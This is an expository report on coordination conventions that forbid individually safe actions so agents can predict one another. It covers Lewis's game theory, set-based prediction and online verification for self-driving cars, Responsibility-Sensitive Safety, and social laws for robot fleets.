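# Coordination conventions that forbid individually safe actions so that autonomous agents can predict one another

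## What a coordination convention is and why individual safety is not enough

A coordination convention is a regular way of behaving that people or machines follow because they expect those around them to follow it too, even though a different one would have worked as well. The standard example is driving on the right. Such conventions often forbid actions that would do no harm on a given occasion, like driving on the left of a road that looks empty, so that everyone sharing a space can predict what the others will do. David Hume wrote about conventions in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the subject its modern form in 1969 using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Engineers now face the same problem with cars, ships, aircraft and robots that steer themselves. An agent, in this report, is any person or machine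 that chooses its own actions in a shared space.

### Two vehicles on an unmarked road

Two vehicles approach each other on a road with no centre line, in a place with no custom about sides. Each driver can keep left or keep right, as seen from the driver's own seat. Either side would be fine for a vehicle that had the road to itself. If both keep right, or both keep left, they pass. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they are on the same strip of road and they crash. Give each driver 1 point for passing and take away 10 for a crash, and the possibilities look like this, with A's score first in each cell:

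| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Its Nash equilibria are the combinations of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. In this game there are three, because both drivers can keep left, both can keep right, or each can toss a fair coin. To see why the coin tosses are an equilibrium, suppose B keeps right with probability *q*. A then earns an average of 11*q* − 10 by keeping right and 1 − 11*q* by keeping left, and the two are equal only when *q* is one half. So if B tosses a fair coin, A can't gain by favoring either side, and the same is true for B if A tosses one. Each driver does badly in this equilibrium, averaging −4.5 points per meeting, because two independent coins disagree half the time. It is also fragile, because if A comes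 to suspect that B favors the right even slightly, A's best reply is to keep right every time.

The drivers can crash because their two coins land independently. If both could see a single coin, and kept right on heads and left on tails, they would still be choosing by chance but would never crash. The economist Robert Aumann developed the theory of such arrangements, which he called correlated equilibria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have since argued that conventions in general are correlated equilibria. A traffic light is an everyday example of a signal that both drivers can see and act on.

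*Convention for One*, a short paper in the tradition that Lewis started, points out that pedestrians could walk wherever they like and adjust as they go, and that keeping to one side mainly saves them mental effort. This seems right for pedestrians. If two walkers who block each other's way choose a side at random, and choose again whenever they fail to match, the chance that they are still blocked after three tries is one in eight, and a bump does little harm. But two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, close the gap at 50 metres a second, so drivers who relied on watching and reacting would not get many tries.

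### Safe against a guess, or safe against the worst

An action is individually safe if it causes no collision, given what the agent observes now and how it expects the other agents to continue. This definition is weak because it relies on the agent's expectations. We can illustrate the weakness by giving each driver a third option, which is to pull onto the verge and wait. This scores 0 whatever the other driver does.

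For a driver who acts on a best guess, keeping right beats waiting on the verge when 11*q* − 10 is more than zero, that is, when the driver is more than about 91% sure that the other will keep right. Suppose A comes from a country that drives on the right and B from one that drives on the left. A is 95% sure that B will keep right, and B is 95% sure that A will keep left. Each calculates an expected score of 0.45, which is better than waiting, so both drive on and are certain to crash. Neither was reckless given what they believed. But they lacked collective safety, the absence of collisions across all the agents together, and neither could have secured it by rechecking their own calculations.

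A cautious driver could instead ignore guesses about the other driver and choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. Keeping right and keeping left each have a worst outcome of −10. Only pulling onto the verge is safe whatever the other driver does, so if both drivers reason this way, both pull over. The result is a deadlock, a state in which agents wait for one another and none can move. Both drivers are unhurt but never reach their destinations, even though the road has plenty of room for both.

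So two agents that each judge safety against a guess about the other can crash, while an agent that judges safety against the worst case can do almost nothing. A convention eases both problems by shortening the list of things the others might do. On a real road, this list becomes a region of space called the reachable set, which contains all the positions a vehicle could occupy at a given time under stated assumptions about how it may move. In this game, if everyone keeps right, the guesser has nothing to guess, and a cautious driver who keeps right scores at least 1. Each driver gives up the option of keeping left but loses nothing, because left was never worth more than right. On real roads, a forbidden action may be worth more than the permitted ones.

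The worst case now assumes that everyone keeps right, so a driver who relies on it needs other drivers to obey nearly always. If a crash is scored at −10, the required rate of obedience is 91%, as before. If it is scored at −1,000, which is closer to how most people regard a head-on collision, the required rate rises to 99.9%.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis wanted to say exactly what separates a convention from any other regularity. (Everyone eats and sleeps, and these are not conventions.) His 1969 definition concerns a population P whose members keep finding themselves in some situation S, and a regularity R in how they behave there. R is a convention if and only if five things hold in every instance of S, and it is common knowledge in P that they hold:

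1. all the members follow R;
2. each member expects all the others to follow R;
3. the members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. each member prefers that all should follow R, provided that everyone, or everyone but one, does so;
5. each member would likewise prefer that all should follow some other regularity R′, provided that everyone, or everyone but one, did so.

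It must be impossible to follow both R and R′ in the same instance of S. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened his definition of convention to allow occasional exceptions.

The fourth condition requires more than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which I have no reason to change what I do. I must also have no reason to want you to change what you do, since your drifting to the left would force me off the road. Lewis called this a coordination equilibrium. The second condition keeps a convention going once it exists. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, a paper on Lewis's theory, describes a loop in which each person expects the others to conform and so has a motive to act in just the way that confirms the others' expectations. The same paper warns that an outsider may find this loop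 hard to interpret. For example, a driver new to a country cannot always tell whether a convention is in force, or which one.

The fifth condition states the sense in which conventions are arbitrary. The choice of side is arbitrary because moving everybody from the right to the left changes nobody's score. Having a common side still matters, because it raises the average score from −4.5 under coin-tossing to 1. Once the others have settled on a side, the choice is no longer arbitrary for a single driver, whose score would drop from 1 to −10 if they switched alone.

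The same holds for signals. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues quote Donald Norman's example of two cars that reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Norman writes that a driver who flashes the headlights in Mexico means "I got here first, keep out of my way", while the same flash in Britain means "please go ahead". Either convention works when both drivers share it. But when a Mexican driver meets a British one, both drive onto the bridge if the Mexican flashes first, and both wait if the British driver does.

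Philosophers have criticized nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and the criticism most relevant to machines is that it requires participants to understand too much. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, imagines a man who keeps left and sincerely believes he does so out of religious conviction, although he would switch at once if keeping left stopped protecting him from head-on collisions. He drives perfectly well despite being wrong about his own motive. Tyler Burge made a similar point about people who do not know that any alternative to their convention exists. It seems sensible to accept this criticism. The looser definition at the start of this section therefore keeps the expectation and the rival regularity but does not require participants to know what the others know, know that the others know it, and so on. Few drivers have ever met that requirement,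 and a simple robot does not need to.

### Conventions, laws and norms

Many driving conventions are also laws, so the two are easily confused. *Toward an Ontology of Regulation* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2007) classifies law-like rules as those backed by the state or a similar authority, which can fine or jail people who break them. A convention can work without such enforcement because whoever breaks it tends to suffer at once. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) adds that the benefit of following a convention grows as more people follow it, whereas the force of a legal rule does not depend on how many people follow it.

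A rough test of whether a rule is a coordination convention is whether people would follow it without enforcement. Without police, drivers would still keep to their side of the road, but they would probably not keep to the speed limit, which many already ignore. Feltovich and colleagues describe a highway where traffic in clear weather runs at perhaps ten over the posted limit, other drivers tolerate slightly more than that, and the formal rule matters mostly when the informal ones fail. An agent will predict this traffic better from drivers' habits than from the posted limit.

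Some norms also differ from conventions because they require a sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia borrows an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which two academics swap houses for a sabbatical. Each would rather not look after the other's house but hopes the other will look after theirs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if neither does. Expecting the other academic to tidy up gives neither of them a selfish reason to do the same. Smit therefore classes a rule that requires cooperation anyway as a moral norm, not a convention. If the two swap houses every summer, however, a practice in which each tidies as long as the other does can sustain itself, and Sugden is willing to call that a convention. The dispute matters less on the road, where a driver sacrifices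 nothing by keeping to the agreed side and will probably never meet the oncoming driver again.

Conventions also turn into norms over time. Lewis expected this because once people see that others count on them to conform and want them to, they come to feel that they ought to, and they reproach or distrust anyone who doesn't. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency. Rational agents could in principle follow a convention without feeling obligated to or wanting to punish violators, and a fleet of robots fits that description fairly well.

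Mellema and colleagues suggest that the change shows when people keep right on an empty street in the middle of the night, even though the original reason has lapsed because there is nobody to bump into. In Smit's opposite example, a driver in Britain has good reason to cross to the right because there is a giant pothole ahead and no other car within a mile. The difficult cases fall between these two, where the road looks empty but the driver cannot be certain that it is. Crossing over just before a blind bend is individually safe if the driver expects no one to come round it, but anyone who does will have relied on the convention to keep the lane clear.

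### Predictability as something agents owe each other

Driving on a busy highway is one example of what Feltovich and colleagues call joint activity, in which what one party does depends on what another does. Their other examples include conversations, dancing and military operations. They argue that the parties to such an activity have to coordinate in time or space, which requires some predictability and order. *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) makes this requirement part of the definition of joint activity. In their paper on animal and human cultures, Feltovich and colleagues call gross mutual unpredictability "almost definitional of disorder". Some of their evidence comes from animal behaviour, where fights are more likely between groups that do not know each other, partly because neither group can predict how the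 other will react to a threat display. The animal evidence makes the claim plausible for machines but includes no measurements of them.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) applies the idea to traffic. People can coordinate by talking, by precedent from earlier dealings, by doing whatever the situation makes obvious, or by convention. Highway drivers have little chance to talk and no earlier dealings, so they have to rely heavily on convention, with help from indicators and brake lights. The paper concludes that if each driver's safety depends on predicting the others, each also has a responsibility to be predictable, a consequence the two-vehicle game leaves implicit. A driver who stops dead on a clear stretch of highway may be hit by the driver behind, who glanced away for a second on the assumption that cars do not do that. Judging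 each action only by whether it harms the one who takes it overlooks this responsibility to others.

One example of such a responsibility written as a rule comes from the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts aboard spacecraft. The robot could unnerve people by suddenly setting off across the cabin, so Feltovich and colleagues wrote a policy that it may not move farther than some distance D until it has signaled for S seconds. They proposed this as a design and left testing for later. Under this policy, an astronaut who has seen no signal knows that the robot will not start a long move within the next S seconds, and can reach across the cabin accordingly. But the robot loses S seconds on every long move, even when nobody is in the way.

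## How a rule narrows what each agent must guard against

A convention lets the two cautious drivers leave the verge by giving each of them fewer things to guard against. The gain can be measured in quantities such as metres of clear road and the speed a driver can safely hold, and software in a moving car can now compute it many times a second.

### Sixty metres of visible road

Two cars approach a bend on a narrow country road from opposite directions, and hedges limit each driver's view to 60 metres. Each driver takes 1 second to react, and each car brakes at 5 m/s². A car travelling at *v* metres per second covers *v* metres before its driver reacts and another *v*²/10 metres while braking to a stop.

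If cars may use any part of the road, each driver has to allow for another car coming head-on, and the two stopping distances together must fit into the 60 metres. At equal speeds each car gets 30 metres, and solving *v* + *v*²/10 = 30 gives about 13 m/s, or 47 km/h. If everyone keeps to their own side, each driver only has to be able to stop for something stationary in the lane, such as a fallen branch, and has the full 60 metres to do it. The same calculation then gives a safe speed of 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, which is about half as fast again with the same brakes and eyesight.

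In return, drivers give up cutting the corner, even on the many occasions when nobody is coming. An exception for drivers who feel sure the bend is clear would remove the benefit, because an oncoming driver can't tell in advance whether one of them is about to come around it.

The higher speed is safe only while drivers obey the rule. If a car comes round the bend on the wrong side and both cars are doing 20 m/s, each covers 20 metres before it starts braking. That leaves each car 10 metres to brake, and they collide while both are still doing about 17 m/s. At 13 m/s they would have stopped in time.

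### Cutting down the region where a car could be

Set-based prediction applies the same reasoning to any road and any mixture of traffic. Most prediction software estimates which movements are likely, but Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that such probabilities cannot prove a manoeuvre is free of collisions. Set-based prediction instead computes each road user's reachable set, and the car plans a path that stays out of it. Koschi and Althoff (2020) give the fullest version in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*.

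The computation starts from the physical limits on a vehicle's motion. By default, Koschi and Althoff assume that a motor vehicle can speed up, brake or swerve at no more than 8 m/s². In 2 seconds, the centre of an oncoming car doing 20 m/s could therefore be anywhere in a disc with a radius of ½ × 8 × 2² = 16 metres. The middle of the disc is 40 metres ahead, where the car would be if it kept its speed and direction. The disc is 32 metres across and covers both lanes and a good deal of the fields on either side, so nobody who had to keep out of it could drive past.

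Koschi and Althoff then apply rules from the international convention on road traffic. A car may not enter a lane meant for the opposite direction, which reduces the disc to a strip one lane wide, say 3.5 metres. It also may not exceed the speed limit, although they allow for drivers who go 20% over. If the limit here is 20 m/s, the car's top speed is 24 m/s. Together with a physical limit on engine power, this moves the far end of the strip from 56 metres to about 45. The near end stays at 24 metres, because the rules don't limit how hard the car may brake. The region shrinks from about 800 square metres to about 73, mostly because of the lane rule. Adding the car's own length and width gives the space to avoid.

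The program repeats this for each short time interval, because checking only separate instants would miss what happens between them. Other rules remove more space. Vehicles may not reverse along the road, must give way where others have priority, and must leave a safe distance when they merge in front of the self-driving car. Without the merging rule, the self-driving car would have to allow for any car in the next lane moving into the space just ahead.

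The program computes a region from each assumption and keeps only the area common to all of them. Each region contains every lawful movement, so their overlap does too. Leaving out a traffic rule therefore makes the prediction wider than necessary but never unsafe, so designers can begin with a few rules and add others later. Including a rule that people break makes the prediction too narrow to be safe, because it excludes places where somebody may turn up.

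### Traffic that the car cannot see

At a blind junction, the car also has to guard against traffic that may not exist. Koschi and Althoff place a "phantom" vehicle wherever a relevant lane crosses the edge of the car's field of view, and allow for every speed from zero to the assumed maximum. At a simulated urban intersection, this produced 3 phantom vehicles, 2 phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles. Rules also narrow which phantom movements the car must guard against. The self-driving car had priority over oncoming traffic, so the program could rule out an unseen oncoming car turning left across its path.

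An earlier planner, in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), used predictions of this kind in three intersection scenarios. It avoided every collision and still moved through traffic at a reasonable pace. The paper suggested tracking hidden areas over time as a further improvement, and *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) does this. Its method considers a possible hidden vehicle only if that vehicle could have stayed hidden throughout the earlier observations while obeying the map and the limits of its own motion. If the car saw a second ago that the space behind a parked van was empty, no stationary car can be there now. The method is meant to find the worst thing a hidden vehicle could do, rather than to steer a car, but it also reduces the number of possibilities to consider. Past observations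 narrow down where a hidden vehicle could start, and rules then limit where it can go.

Other work estimates how likely each patch of hidden road is to be occupied. *Don't double it* (2026) improves on such estimates and addresses the problem of redundant predictions, which give the planner many candidate trajectories to process. These estimates help a car drive sensibly, but they don't give it a region it can treat as certainly clear.

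### Four drives near Munich

Koschi and Althoff tested their predictions on public roads on 13 March 2019. A BMW 7 Series made four trips along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. Over 29,818 planning cycles, the software made predictions for 163,715 detected road users and objects and 211,863 phantoms. Predicting 2 seconds ahead took about 10 milliseconds per cycle on average.

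The predictions ran live, but the authorities had not approved letting the car drive itself by them, so Koschi and Althoff computed its trajectories afterwards from the recordings. They found collision-free ones in all but a few situations. In one of these, the software lacked the information that an oncoming car had to give way, so the predicted region for that car spread across the test car's lane and left no safe trajectory. This is close to a natural experiment on the value of a priority rule, but an imperfect one, because the map also lacked a lane for a cyclist riding alongside and the software had to allow for the cyclist going almost anywhere.

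The drives also produced a count of broken assumptions. Whenever the software observed something that its assumptions excluded, it relaxed or dropped the assumption for that road user. Here is how often this happened for some of them:

| Assumption | Share of road users for whom the software relaxed it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles stay within 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
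| Motor vehicles do not reverse along the road | 2.01% |
| Motor vehicles stay in permitted lanes and on the road | 2.27% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes and on the road | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these apparent breaches to noisy measurements or gaps in the map, such as a missing cycle lane, rather than to lawbreaking. But the software has to respond to an apparent breach whether or not it is real, so for cyclists the lane rule narrowed what the software had to guard against much less than it should in theory.

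### Legal safety and the plan kept in reserve

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, since anyone can drive into the back of it. These researchers aim instead for legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users move lawfully. Koschi and Althoff add that if every road user were legally safe, there would be no collisions at all. Agents could then keep one another safe by each following its own share of the rules, without working out a joint plan.

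Manufacturers cannot test every situation in advance, so Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, proposed checking each planned trajectory while the car is driving. The procedure, which Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, develops in full, runs as follows:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory.
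2. The safety layer predicts every lawful movement of the surrounding traffic.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory, a continuation that branches off from the proposal and brings the car to a state in which it can remain safe indefinitely. Coming to a standstill in a suitable place is one example.
4. If the first stretch of the proposal and the fail-safe continuation both stay clear of the predicted regions, the car drives that first stretch.
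5. If not, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory that it found in the previous cycle.

A car that starts with one verified fail-safe trajectory therefore always has another to fall back on. Pek notes elsewhere that many earlier methods could detect an unsafe situation but had no alternative plan. Koschi and Althoff describe a parking-lot trial in which a BMW 5 Series followed a path at 2 m/s with a planner that ignored pedestrians. When a pedestrian stood in the way, the safety layer could not verify a new trajectory, so the car carried out the last verified one and stopped. It set off again after the pedestrian had walked away.

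Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the legal-safety result in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). They tested their software on recordings of real urban traffic incidents. It never proposed an unsafe route, according to the publisher's release, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*. Pek's thesis covers left turns at an urban intersection, lane changes in dense traffic, jaywalking pedestrians and more than a hundred runs in a test vehicle. The safety layer kept the car safe even when the ordinary planner was deliberately set to ignore other traffic. Pek also reports no overly cautious driving in tests on recorded traffic.

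People in a recording cannot react to the car, so the replays will not show an impatient driver behind pulling out to overtake it when it brakes. The proof has a similar limitation. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, compare formal proof with simulated and on-road testing, and rate proof highest for coverage of possible scenarios but lowest for the realism of its models.

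Because the safety layer does not depend on how the ordinary planner works, researchers have begun to put it around language models. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) had GPT-4o rank three driving actions for each situation, then used reachable sets to find the highest-ranked safe one. In one urban scene, where the model was instructed to drive faster, its first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This failed the check because within 2.4 seconds the car would have had no position left that was clear of the vehicle ahead. The second choice also failed, and the third, slowing down and staying in lane, passed.

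Their highway simulations also offer a direct comparison between guarding against a best guess and guarding against a whole set of movements. In one version, the software assumed that other cars would simply continue at constant speed. In another, it used set-based prediction. Lin and colleagues ran each version 30 times in each of three settings:

| Setting | Constant-speed guess | Set-based prediction |
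|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, lighter traffic | 83.3% without a collision; 114.4 m travelled | 100%; 113.6 m |
| Four lanes, denser traffic | 73.3%; 93.7 m | 100%; 88.6 m |
| Five lanes, denser traffic | 83.3%; 98.7 m | 100%; 86.4 m |

Set-based prediction removed every collision and reduced the distance travelled by between 1% and 12%, counting only runs that finished. When Lin and colleagues also required the self-driving car to obey three traffic rules, on following distance, needless braking and the speed limit, the distances fell to between 70 and 86 metres, and the car made emergency manoeuvres in about a quarter of the time steps. Part of this drop is an artefact of the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake hard to open a gap.

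### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye specified how far apart two vehicles must be in each type of encounter and what each must do when they get too close, instead of computing regions for all the surrounding traffic. They called these rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because they also assign responsibility for a crash. Koschi and Althoff consider the two approaches compatible, with RSS specifying acceptable behaviour for the self-driving car and their own predictions specifying it for everyone else.

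For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- *u*, the speed of the rear car;
- *w*, the speed of the front car;
- *ρ*, the response time of the rear car;
- *a*, the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that response time;
- *b*, the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
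- *B*, the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because even a car in an emergency stop keeps moving as it brakes. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 m/s², the formula gives 20 + 1 + 48.4 − 25, or about 44 metres. If the follower had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need about 69 metres. The distance rule that Lin and colleagues derived from German traffic law has the same form but leaves out the acceleration during the response time.

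When two cars approach head-on, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a lower braking rate for the car in its correct lane than for the car on the wrong side, so the driver who broke the convention has to brake harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, both respond in 1 second without accelerating, and the expected braking rates are 3 m/s² for the lawful car and 6 m/s² for the intruder. Their stopping distances are about 87 and 53 metres, so they must begin to respond while still 140 metres apart. The lawful driver can brake more gently but still has to brake. RSS likewise holds that right of way is given, not taken, so a car with priority must avoid hitting one that fails to yield if it can do so safely.

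RSS comes with a proof that if all road users follow it, there will be no collisions. The proof is by induction. If the cars begin at safe distances, and each makes the prescribed response whenever a distance becomes dangerous, they never reach a state from which a crash is unavoidable. (Cai and colleagues prove a similar result, with a guarantee of progress, for a protocol that all cars share.) The proof assumes that every car measures the others correctly, that brakes and road surface allow braking at a rate of at least *b*, that nobody takes longer than *ρ* to respond, and that nobody brakes harder than *B*. The guarantee can fail if any of these assumptions is false. For example, if the front car in the earlier example can actually brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the follower who left 44 metres is 5 metres short. For a single RSS car among ordinary drivers, the guarantee is only that the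 car will not be to blame for a collision, under the model's own definition of blame.

Someone therefore has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. The engineering association IEEE published a standard on this, IEEE 2846-2022. For common driving situations, it lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake and how long a driver may take to respond. It doesn't set the numbers, so manufacturers with quite different values of *B* could both conform.

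### The freezing robot

Without rules to narrow them, worst-case predictions soon fill the available space. For example, a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide meets a person walking towards it. The person is half a metre wide and might drift to either side at half a metre per second. After 3 seconds, the person could be anywhere in a region 3.5 metres across, which is wider than the corridor, so the robot has no safe way forward. If people keep to the right, that region stops at the middle of the corridor, which leaves 1.5 metres free for the robot.

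Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Once a crowd is dense enough, a planner rates every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although people get through the same crowd without trouble. Trautman and Krause argued that a robot could freeze even with accurate predictions for each person, because people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap until they make one. They therefore disagreed with the usual diagnosis, illustrated by the corridor example, that the predictions are too wide. People get through by making room for each other, so Trautman and Krause built a model that predicts the movements of the robot and the crowd jointly. With it, the robot can plan for others to step aside a little as it approaches. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, a planner with this model did about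 as well as the pedestrians, or better.

Their argument implies that narrowing can only help so much. A lane rule works on a road because it leaves part of the road empty. A packed station concourse may have no empty part, and shrinking the region each person might occupy to a sharp outline would not create one. The robot must then assume that people will give way to it. That assumption is also a kind of rule about what others will do, but it depends on the robot's own behaviour and is much harder to state in advance.

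### When someone breaks the assumed rule

The guarantees of all these methods hold only if other people follow the rules. Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is still better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer no guarantee. This is a fair point about guarantees, but a probabilistic planner can give some small weight to the possibility that a driver is about to run a red light. A set-based planner that relies on the priority rule ignores that possibility until the violation begins.

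*SPOT*, CommonRoad's software tool for set-based prediction by Koschi and Althoff, adapts when a road user breaks one of its assumptions. As soon as it detects the violation, it removes the assumption for that road user only. A car that has crossed the centre line gets a predicted region that covers both lanes, while other road users keep their narrow ones. SPOT loosens numerical limits in a similar way. If a driver is doing 1.5 times the speed limit, it starts to allow for 1.6 times.

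Whether this helps depends on how early the violation becomes visible. If a car drifts into the wrong lane 150 metres ahead on a straight road and both cars are doing 20 m/s, they need a combined 120 metres to stop, using the braking and reaction times from the bend. The software can widen its prediction and plan again in time, provided the other driver brakes too. At the bend, the wrong-side car appears 60 metres away. The software widens its prediction immediately, but the car is already going too fast to guarantee that it can avoid a collision. The fail-safe trajectory doesn't restore that guarantee, because the software checked it against a prediction that left the wrong side of the road empty. Fail-safe trajectories protect against surprising but lawful behaviour, and against failures of the car's own planner, such as a language model that loses its connection. They may still help against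 a sudden violation, since hard braking is often the right response, but nothing has been proved about that case. Koschi and Althoff accept that some collisions will be inevitable and suggest that the car should then try to reduce the damage.

Designers can add some protection in advance by relying on the rule a little less. Koschi and Althoff do this with speed limits when they allow for drivers who go 20% over. At the bend, full protection against cars on the wrong side would mean going back to 13 m/s and losing all the speed the rule had gained. A smaller reduction gives partial protection. If both drivers slow from 20 to 16 m/s and one is on the wrong side, they will still collide, but at about 11 m/s each instead of 17, with little more than a third of the impact energy. Whether that justifies slowing everyone by a fifth depends on how often drivers come round the bend on the wrong side.

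## Designing rules before the agents meet

Whoever fills a building with robots can write the rules before any of them move, whereas a self-driving car must follow existing traffic rules. In the early 1990s, Stanford's Gofer project aimed to put about a hundred mobile robots into a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) used this plan to argue against two obvious ways of preventing conflicts between the robots. If one person programmed all the robots, that person would have to foresee every interaction and start again whenever a robot joined or left. If everyone programmed freely, the robots would have to settle conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or by asking a central controller, and there might be so many conflicts that they did little else.

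Their alternative was a social law, a set of restrictions that the designer fixes in advance. Each agent is free to plan within them. Every programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to do the same. Keeping to the right of a path is a simple example.

### What a law does to the outcome of an action

A robot deciding whether to turn left at a junction must predict where the turn will take it. The prediction would be certain if the robot's programmer knew exactly what every other robot was about to do. A programmer who knows nothing about the other robots has to allow for both a completed turn and a collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz's model falls between these extremes, and the prediction depends on the law in force.

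The model gives each agent a set of states it can be in and a set of actions it can take. A constraint pairs an action with a condition, and forbids the action whenever the condition holds. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. The model then has a function T(*s*, *a*, *L*), which gives the set of states an agent might end up in if it takes action *a* in state *s* while everyone is under law *L*. This function has to satisfy two requirements:

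- if *L* forbids *a* in state *s*, the set is empty;
- if *L* is stricter than another law *M*, meaning that it forbids everything *M* forbids and possibly more, then T(*s*, *a*, *L*) contains nothing that is not already in T(*s*, *a*, *M*).

A stricter law never makes the result of a permitted action less certain, and usually makes it more certain, because the other agents have fewer ways to interfere. But the same law also leaves the agent with fewer actions to choose from. At the junction, a good traffic rule ensures that a permitted left turn can't end in a collision, but it also forbids the robot from turning left at certain moments. A law against ever entering the junction would prevent all collisions there, but it would also prevent the robot from ever making the turn.

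### Useful laws

To exclude laws like that one, the designer lists the focal states, the states an agent may need to start from or reach. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. The plan can branch, so the agent's next action can depend on the state it has reached.

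A law can prevent every collision and still cause deadlock. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) gives the example of a rule that lets a vehicle enter a junction only when the crossing road is empty. Two vehicles that arrive together on crossing roads will then wait forever. A rule that vehicles cross one at a time, in rotation, avoids both collision and deadlock.

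Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete. This means a program can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method for finding one that stays fast in every case as the number of states grows, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The solver gets a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" and must make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the list into a staircase with one step per clause. The agent can climb the step for this clause by taking the action "*x*", but only if the law forbids "not *x*". It can also climb by "*y*" if the law forbids "not *y*", or by "not *z*" if the law forbids "*z*". A law that gets the agent to the top amounts to a solution of the puzzle. The difficulty is that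 the designer can't settle the prohibitions one at a time, because forbidding "not *x*" opens this step but may remove the only action that would have worked on a later one.

The problem becomes tractable, with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states *n*, if all of the following hold:

- the number of transitions that can change any given state is at most of the order of log *n*;
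- the number of focal states stays below a fixed limit;
- between any two focal states there is a lawful plan that passes through the same sequence of states every time, whatever the others do;
- there is also always a lawful plan that takes at most of the order of log *n* / log log *n* steps.

If a designer keeps the limit on transitions but drops any one of the other conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length is severe. Ignoring constant factors, it is log *n* / log log *n*, or about 5 steps for a million states.

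The problem is also tractable in a more realistic case, where a robot's state splits into a modest number of separate components, such as location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each one. A law about shutting windows, for instance, doesn't affect how a robot's location changes. Shoham and Tennenholtz also point out that the designer solves the problem only once, before the robots start work, so a slow computation is acceptable. Sometimes no computation is necessary. For example, a designer can see that keeping right is useful without simulating the routes that drivers will plan.

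### Robots on a grid

The same paper designs traffic laws by hand for *m* robots on a grid of *n* by *n* points, which might represent warehouse aisles. In each unit of time, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays still. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. Standing still uses time but no energy. Two robots collide if they are at the same point at the same time. Destinations arrive at random times, and a robot only has to reach its destination, not stay there. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe the setting as idealised and offer the results mainly as a demonstration.

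In Shoham and Tennenholtz's first law, the robots have no sensors. All of them move constantly along one closed circuit that snakes through every point of the grid, which leaves the individual programmer nothing to decide. No robot can catch up with the one in front, so there are no collisions, and each robot reaches any destination in a number of steps of the order of *n*². On a grid with *n* = 100, a robot whose destination is the point just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. They assume fewer than *n* robots, although this law would work with a robot on every point, since all the robots would move at once.

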